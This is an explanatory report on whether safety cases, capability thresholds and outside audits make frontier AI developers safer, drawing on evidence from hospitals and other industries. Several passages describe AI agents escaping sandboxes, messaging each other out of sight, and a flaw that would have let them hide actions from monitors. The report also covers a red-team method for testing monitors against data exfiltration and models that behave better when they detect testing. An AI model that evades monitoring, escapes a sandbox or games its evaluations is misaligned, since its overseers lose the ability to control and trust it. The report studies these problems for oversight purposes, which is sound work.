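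Sujan and colleagues were part of a team that reviewed safety cases in six British industries in early 2011. Experts on each industry surveyed its literature, two others checked each survey, and a workshop of practitioners discussed the results. The team found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted the method because it seemed sensible to write the reasoning down. An evaluation of the rules for chemical plants found no direct evidence of fewer accidents, though a study of oil and gas companies in Australia and New Zealand reported that people there considered safety cases the most effective approach. Aircraft certification has an excellent safety record and doesn't require safety cases.

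This doesn't prove that safety cases are useless, because major accidents are too rare for an easy comparison, and Britain's railways adopted safety cases during privatisation, which changed much else at the same time. But several of the reviewers had helped to develop safety-case methods, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefits. Calling a transfer superficial assumes that the practice worked in its original industry, and nobody has established that for safety cases. An AI developer could faithfully copy the British nuclear industry's use of them and still not know how much safety it had gained.

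### What happened in health care

Since 2013, companies that make software for the English health service and organisations that install it have each had to write a "clinical safety case". The rule would cover a tool that drafts discharge letters. It grew out of a 2004 review of the health service's national computer programme, which had no formal risk assessment. Officials based the rule on a defence standard and recruited safety engineers from other industries to teach the method. According to Sujan and colleagues, no one had published data by 2016 on whether the method reduced harm.

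After receiving more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration asked pump makers for a document similar to a safety case. It limited the request to pumps because it had no experience with the method. It also hadn't published incident rates for the pumps. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) reports that England's health investigators still suggested safety cases for "smart" infusion pumps in December 2020.

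Software and pumps resemble the engineered systems that safety cases were made for, but the care patients receive as they move through a hospital doesn't. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the first documented attempt to write safety cases for this care. Teams at nine British hospital sites took part in a programme that ran from 2011 to 2016. Each chose a *clinical pathway*, a route through care such as prescribing for emergency admissions, then mapped it, looked for hazards and tried to reduce them. The researchers carried out 143 interviews, 15 of them with senior leaders, and analysed the 13 safety cases that the teams produced, one fewer than expected.

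The teams were good at finding hazards. The median safety case listed 22, and staff discovered things about their hospitals that they hadn't known after years of working there. One team found 99 ways its pathway could fail, judged its reliability unacceptable and called for a radical redesign. But no team could make a clear claim, backed by a strong argument, that its pathway was safe, and some just listed what the project had done. None explicitly discussed whether it had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable.

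The teams lacked several things that a nuclear operator has:

- Trained safety engineers. Clinicians had to learn the methods while doing their ordinary jobs.
- Authority. Many hazards came from short staffing or computer systems that couldn't exchange data, which the teams couldn't fix and sometimes the hospital's board couldn't either.
- A clear boundary. A pathway involves dozens of devices, guidelines and departments, and the teams struggled to decide where it ended.
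- An agreed level of acceptable risk, which Sujan and colleagues found missing throughout health care.
- A regulator. The safety cases went to the hospital's own leaders, who could ignore them.

Hospital leaders had reasons to hesitate over safety cases. One compared the situation to a council that pays for a pedestrian crossing only after somebody has died there. A hospital with a limited budget has to choose between fixing a hazard that might hurt someone and fixing one that already has. Another leader feared that safety cases would divert money to whichever pathway happened to have one. A hospital could also need hundreds of them, which is more than anyone would read.

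Liberati and colleagues couldn't measure whether patients became safer, and no regulator was involved, so we can't use the study to predict what a compulsory scheme would achieve. Still, the hospital teams' safety cases were more honest than the one for the Nimrod aircraft. Some teams told their boards plainly that their processes were unsafe. But a hospital can't close its emergency pathway while it redesigns it, because the patients would have nowhere else to go. An AI developer that receives the same warning can stop a training run. It would lose time and money, but no patients would be turned away.

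### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, during its second training pause, OpenAI said developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

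The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines, which are concrete. Developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. Developers should also test their own sandboxes by trying to break out of them, and store transcripts where no agent can alter them. Automatic graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model marked on its reasoning may learn to disguise it. If nobody answers a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

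Several senior managers would review each safety case, including a research director or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Several vetoes are better than one only if the reviewers think independently. If each of three independent reviewers has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one will notice it 88% of the time. If all three rely on the same briefing from the training team, the chance that any of them notices it could be close to 50%.

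The September guidelines covered training but not the use of models inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced, and says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. A committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation oversees these decisions. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September plan might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

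The review could easily be rushed. In the 1980s a public inquiry into a single British reactor design took almost two years, and it was based largely on the design's safety case. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of its predecessor. A reviewer who has a week to read a few hundred pages will probably only check that every section is there.

### What the engineers of critical systems warn about

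The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has done much of the early work on what an AI safety case should contain. In 2025, researchers from the institute and Redwood Research sketched one for an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out data. A *red team*, which tests the system by attacking it, makes the agent try to get data past the company's monitors. The company must then defend three claims: that the red team got the agent to try as skilfully as it could, that the monitors will work at least as well in real use, and that the estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The first claim is the most fragile, because if the red team doesn't draw out the agent's full ability, the monitors will look better than they are. In July, OpenAI's agents found ways out that its staff hadn't anticipated.

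The institute also invited criticism from outside the field. At its conference in November 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, two engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, compared AI developers' frameworks with the way engineers build flight controls. They divide that work into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the weather, the sensors and the people.
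2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements that limit those dangers.
5. Check that the requirements really cover them all.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the requirements.
8. Assemble everything into a safety case.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers got the verification wrong. The fatal mistakes came from requirements that didn't cover a danger. On the 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the failure of one sensor. This should worry AI developers, who put most of their effort into testing how a finished model behaves. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared internal system. More testing of the model's answers wouldn't have revealed that system, but a search for hazards in the surrounding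 network might have.

Open-ended use makes the first five steps hard for a general-purpose model, and the lack of understanding that Byrnes described makes specification and verification hard too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think businesses that build products on a model must do much of the work, and the developer should ask which general claims would help those businesses most. For instance, the hospital in the example would benefit from a guarantee that the developer won't change the model without notice, since a change would invalidate its 3,000 tests.

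They were also disappointed that, apart from one research proposal, the frameworks considered only weak evidence such as red-teaming. The usual remedy for a fault was to adjust the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They wanted independent guards around the model. OpenAI has since added some, including sandboxes, separate virtual machines and networks with no internet connection. But its monitors depend partly on models writing down their real intentions. In October, METR and Redwood Research also reported that agents could have used a flaw in OpenAI's systems to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified this.

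Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint that the frameworks concentrate on malicious users and extreme future systems is partly out of date, because in 2026 the agents themselves caused much of the trouble. Their broader point, that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings and not of a model alone, still applies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, likewise define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as an argument that a system is safe to deploy "in a given context". By that definition, even a good document about a training run is only part of a safety case.

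### What crossing a threshold changed

A release threshold lets the developer avoid most of this work. As long as a model can't do something dangerous, the developer can rely on the argument from inability, and the threshold marks roughly where that argument stops being valid.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

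On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It paused Astra jobs that didn't meet stricter security rules, and many were still on hold later that month, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involved tools. Staff who receive a serious alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required for the activity it covers.

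The Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks before, so the threshold can't fully explain the delays. But OpenAI linked the wider monitoring of Astra specifically to the decision of 7 August, and it acted while the Critical level was still only a possibility. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers.

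Anthropic had a similar experience with its threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make them. It therefore added classifiers that screen conversations and block dangerous answers, required two people to approve access to the model's weights, and limited how fast data could leave its servers, which makes the weights harder to steal. Anthropic released the model the same day it introduced these measures. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by the most sophisticated insiders.

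In both cases the company took on real burdens, but the threshold did not prevent a release. That is acceptable if the safeguards were good enough, but the threshold doesn't settle whether they were. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so somebody has to argue that a particular set does so, and that argument is a safety case even if the company calls it something else.

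Capability thresholds also miss failures that come from a model's behaviour. A separate, unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level. OpenAI's most expensive release decision so far, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, was also a response to the model's behaviour in tests, which none of the framework's three capabilities covers.

### Who sets the limit

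In most dangerous industries, the company that wants to operate doesn't choose the limit.

| Limit | Who sets it | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic failures of an aircraft | Aviation regulators | Failures per flight hour |
| Intolerable risk to the public in Britain | Safety regulator | Chance of death per year |
| "Systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act | Lawmakers, and the European Commission can update it | Mainly computation used in training |
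| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI | Dangerous capability |
| Anthropic's weapons threshold | Anthropic | Dangerous capability |

A developer that sets its own limit can use inside knowledge and respond quickly, and a limit on dangerous capability is more informative than one on computation. But the developer can also move the limit, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. The company said the changes would tighten the framework, and much of the text dated from 2023, so a revision was probably overdue. Still, outsiders would trust a threshold more if the company couldn't rewrite it just as its models were reaching it.

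Around the start of December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to the Greek trade magazine InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before its models passed each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, and complained that it had paused its own training without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

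It also relies heavily on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the measure is attractive because it tends to improve steadily as models get more capable.

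Perplexity would be an awkward basis for a shared limit, though, because it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 16. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 16. If it is two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Developers could fix this by measuring per character on the same text. But perplexity also doesn't reflect the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged both difficulties. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

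### How both practices do on the four questions

Thresholds have led developers to delay work and restrict access, but so far they have not stopped a release. It is too early to tell whether safety cases change decisions. There is no public example of a manager vetoing a training run because of a safety case, and the halts of 2026 mostly followed incidents or failed tests. Anthropic has said that its six-week delay in training new models was unrelated to any incident. This suggests that a developer can slow down without waiting for an accident, but it isn't evidence for either thresholds or safety cases.

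Nobody has shown that safety cases reduced accidents in industry, so any explanation of their success is partly a guess. The best guess is that they had a demanding reviewer. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes the principles it uses to judge a safety case, employs specialists who can apply them, and can refuse a licence. OpenAI has the specialists and its managers can stop a run, which puts it well ahead of the hospital teams. But no reviewer outside the company can reject its safety cases, so for now they lack what probably mattered most in industry. The planned industry standards body could supply common principles for judging safety cases, but it would also need the power to reject them.

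An outsider is more likely to catch a developer that ignores a threshold than one that writes a weak safety case. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. California could fine a large developer that openly ignored its own published threshold, and its law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a developer mostly decides for itself, using its own tests, whether a model has crossed the threshold. A weak safety case is even harder to detect because the document may be confidential, as safety cases usually are in other industries, and judging it requires an expert and a lot of time.

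Catastrophes are too rare to show whether either practice is failing. Individual claims in a safety case turn out to be false much more often, and a developer could count those without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose its safety cases contain 40 separate claims, such as "agents in this test can't contact each other", and the authors give each one a 95% chance of being true. About two should be false. If incidents and red teams disprove ten, the authors are overconfident.

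## Outside audits and inspections

A company that wants to release a model also judges, under its own safety framework, whether the model is safe enough. In an *outside audit*, people the developer doesn't employ examine its safety practices, which gives the public a second opinion. Outside inspectors have examined hospitals for decades, and researchers have tried to measure whether the inspections make patients more likely to survive.

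People use "audit" for several different jobs. If a hospital claims to be good at preventing infections, an auditor could check the paperwork by reading its hand-washing policy and training records, inspect the practice by watching whether doctors on a ward wash their hands, or test the result by counting infections. The paperwork can be excellent even when doctors don't wash their hands. At a frontier AI developer, an auditor could check paperwork such as the safety framework and the records of release decisions, inspect the practice by watching, for example, what staff do when a monitor raises an alert, or test the model itself.

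Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make such results mean much outside the settings tested. This limitation is a good reason for outsiders to examine the company as well as its models.

### Deaths during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission's hospital inspectors arrive unannounced and usually stay for a few days. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used these visits as a natural experiment. They compared Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Hospitals didn't choose the week, so the two groups should have been equally ill.

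In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in ordinary weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22), or nearly 300 fewer deaths among about 245,000 patients. The effect was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real fall was bigger than 99.5% of the resulting changes.

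Nobody knows what staff did differently during inspections. Doctors may simply have paid more attention. There was no detectable change in the rate of one common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest, or a general index of patient safety. The confidence interval for the drop in deaths almost reaches zero, so the true effect could be tiny. But if the effect is real, the same staff with the same equipment kept more patients alive while inspectors were in the building than they did a week or two earlier or later.

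In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) looked for a lasting benefit of accreditation by comparing 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state inspectors reviewed instead. They used records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over who had one of 15 common illnesses or underwent one of six common operations.

| Within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
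| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. Patients rated the state-reviewed hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had about the same death and readmission rates as those accredited by its competitors.

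The two studies are consistent with inspectors improving care for only a week and accreditation being worthless, but they don't establish either claim. Every hospital in the second study was inspected, so it compares private inspection with public inspection and can't show what would happen with none. The difference in medical deaths, 0.4 points, is also about three times the effect of an inspection week. Accreditation may have caused that difference, or it may exist because accredited hospitals tend to be larger and better equipped.

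Other research on accreditation is more favourable, but much of it has weak comparisons. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none concluded that accreditation did harm overall. Several of the positive studies found that hospitals that complied closely with the standards had lower mortality than those that didn't. This comparison is weak because a well-run hospital is likely to meet the standards and have low mortality whether or not an accreditor visits.

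*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that 30-day deaths among heart-attack and stroke patients in South Korea fell after their hospitals were accredited. But it only compared results before and after accreditation, a method that would also have made Matching Michigan look successful. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a controlled design and found no significant overall gains. Deaths in hospital may even have risen. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but doubted it because deaths from heart attacks rose too.

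Accreditors also study themselves. In *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011) found that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission performed better on published measures of care. Four of the five authors worked for the Joint Commission. The result could still be correct, but it would be more convincing if independent researchers repeated it.

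### A proposal for levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for AI auditing. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally, and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to a chatbot.

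An audit can be anything from a week of testing to a search for deliberate deception, so the plan has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and assesses the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

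The levels would help most with a problem that hospitals never solved. Patients can't learn much from a hospital's accreditation, because a hospital either has it or doesn't, and about three quarters of the hospitals that Lam and colleagues studied had it. With a stated level, readers can at least see how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, which in AI can happen within days.

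The plan is less definite about money. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. The plan also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A body modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors would audit the AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Many of the plan's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits, though several of the proposed rules would also make their work harder.

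### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can restrict what the bank does.

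Anthropic had its first team in place by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but it can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking much more control over publication, so the evaluators seem to have won concessions by negotiating.

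METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August. METR therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, though it still needs the company's permission to assess its models.

The evaluator that Anthropic named first, the consulting firm Accenture, is in a weaker position. Anthropic pays Accenture, which is doing the work through its AI business, Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from the inside while doing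 other significant business with it, a standard Accenture would not meet.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will ask whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

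These organisations are serious and ask useful questions, but they don't have an employee's access. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

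OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

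Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harshest version of this criticism and adds that OpenAI can often also approve the members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article lists come mostly from the assessors' own announcements. Employees may also be reluctant to speak openly to assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

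### The White House Accord and California's law

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promise four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks whether the safeguards work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who checks again, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

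The Accord leaves out most of what determines an audit's quality. There is no government-appointed auditor and no set testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the text doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the omissions in the Accord, which is short.

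California's SB 53 is binding but requires less. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary that covers, among other things, how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators would comply by truthfully saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

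| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | What follows a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The company chooses, on standard terms; payment needs reform | Model internals, training, governance records, staff | The board gets the full report, and sometimes a regulator does |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no fee | Roughly an employee's | METR can publish it; Anthropic decides what to do |
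| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses and pays | More limited so far | Anthropic decides what to do |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses | Selected models and data, approved staff | Apollo can publish it, with redactions; OpenAI decides what to do |
| White House Accord | The company chooses | Unspecified | A board committee oversees the repair |
| California's SB 53 | No audit required | None required | No audit findings to act on |

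### What the auditors have found so far

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger of its models automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of that section. The second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. There is no sign that the review delayed a model.

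The most important finding so far came on 5 November, after METR had spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, in a project separate from the embedded team's work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with the data, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

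METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. His argument is fair, but it poses a problem for auditing. Unlike audited accounts, which a company can publish without helping anyone else commit fraud, evidence that AI research is accelerating dangerously may also show others how to accelerate it.

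Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Her opinion had no formal effect, so what happened next depended on Anthropic. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. If an aviation regulator's inspector believed an aircraft had exceeded a certified limit, the manufacturer wouldn't decide whether the inspector was right.

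### Behaviour that changes under inspection

Barnett and colleagues' result raises a problem for every kind of inspection, which is that people can behave differently once they know an inspector has arrived. The visits in the study were unannounced, which stops a hospital from preparing for weeks but doesn't prevent this change in behaviour. A developer has even more control over what inspectors see if it knows the dates, selects the records and approves the employees they interview.

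A surgeon may be more careful in front of an inspector, but a heart monitor works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. In AI, the product can also behave differently under inspection, because some models detect when they are being tested.

Test results can be misleading when an agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it exceed its instructions in only 0.1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be a tenth of the real rate.

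The best remedy in both cases is to examine records that nobody made for the auditor. These include the company's old messages, logs of how quickly staff responded to alerts, and drafts of safety reports, as well as transcripts of the model's ordinary work. If 10,000 ordinary transcripts contain 100 violations and 10,000 tests contain 10, the auditor learns that the real rate is about 1% and that the tests understate it by a factor of ten.

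This makes access to Slack more important than it may seem, and also limits Apollo's assessment. One claim Apollo will examine is that models haven't tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. The evidence OpenAI has promised includes the behaviour its monitoring flagged. The flagged cases wouldn't include any attempt the monitoring missed, so Apollo would also need a random sample of the unflagged behaviour.

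Embedding evaluators for a long time could also help, because people can't stay on their best behaviour for months and they get used to being observed. But an evaluator who works alongside the staff every day may come to share their assumptions about which risks are normal. Rotating the evaluators would limit this, though each new group would need training.

### Are weak audits worth having?

Even an audit without enforcement power leaves a record. If something goes wrong later, a court or legislator can use it to ask how the company responded to the findings. Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic could have known that the August report understated the acceleration. Such audits also find problems to fix. METR's *Updates* lists exercises for March and October in which staff spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. Both exercises found new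 vulnerabilities.

Audits also create expectations. Once Altman had promised employee-like access, journalists and researchers could compare OpenAI's announcement with his promise, and they did so within a day. The Accord's signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. There is a precedent for this in Britain's health investigator, which started without legal powers and got them later.

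The argument against weak audits is that they give companies credit they haven't earned. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Politicians can make the same mistake. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" while declining to regulate them. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, whose terms are so loose that almost any assessment would satisfy them. An audit that persuades Congress that a regulator is unnecessary could do more harm than it prevents by finding flaws.

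So far the first case looks stronger in AI, mainly because the auditors have published unwelcome findings. A company gets little undeserved credit when an auditor reports that the company's own account was too reassuring. That could change as audits become routine and firms with other business to protect take over more of the work. It would help if every audit report prominently stated what the auditor couldn't examine, as Apollo's terms allow it to, and if companies stopped calling an assessment independent without saying who chose the questions.

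### The four questions

As far as is publicly known, no outside audit has stopped a training run or a release. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but because of its own tests. Auditors have contradicted a company's public account and exposed flaws in monitoring. Those findings are useful, but they hurt a developer much less than delaying a model would.

Whether outside audits of AI developers retain what made the original practice work depends on which industry the practice came from. Hospital accreditation is a poor model because its benefit is uncertain even in hospitals. In aviation and banking, inspectors matter largely because the authority that sends them can act on what they find. METR's arrangement with Anthropic places a reviewer inside the company, as bank examiners are placed inside banks, but without a regulator's authority. The right to publish findings partly substitutes for that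 authority, but only with companies that care about their reputation.

Outsiders can easily see whether a developer has an auditor, but they can't tell how much was withheld from the auditor unless the auditor is free to say so. A signatory that quietly ignored the Accord would face embarrassment at most. California can penalise a developer for misreporting the role of its outside evaluators, but not for having none.

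Outcome data could show an audit failing if two auditors sometimes examined the same system. Suppose two teams independently search a monitoring system for flaws. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they both missed about five. The true total will be higher if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different task, so it would need to give two of them the same task to make this comparison.
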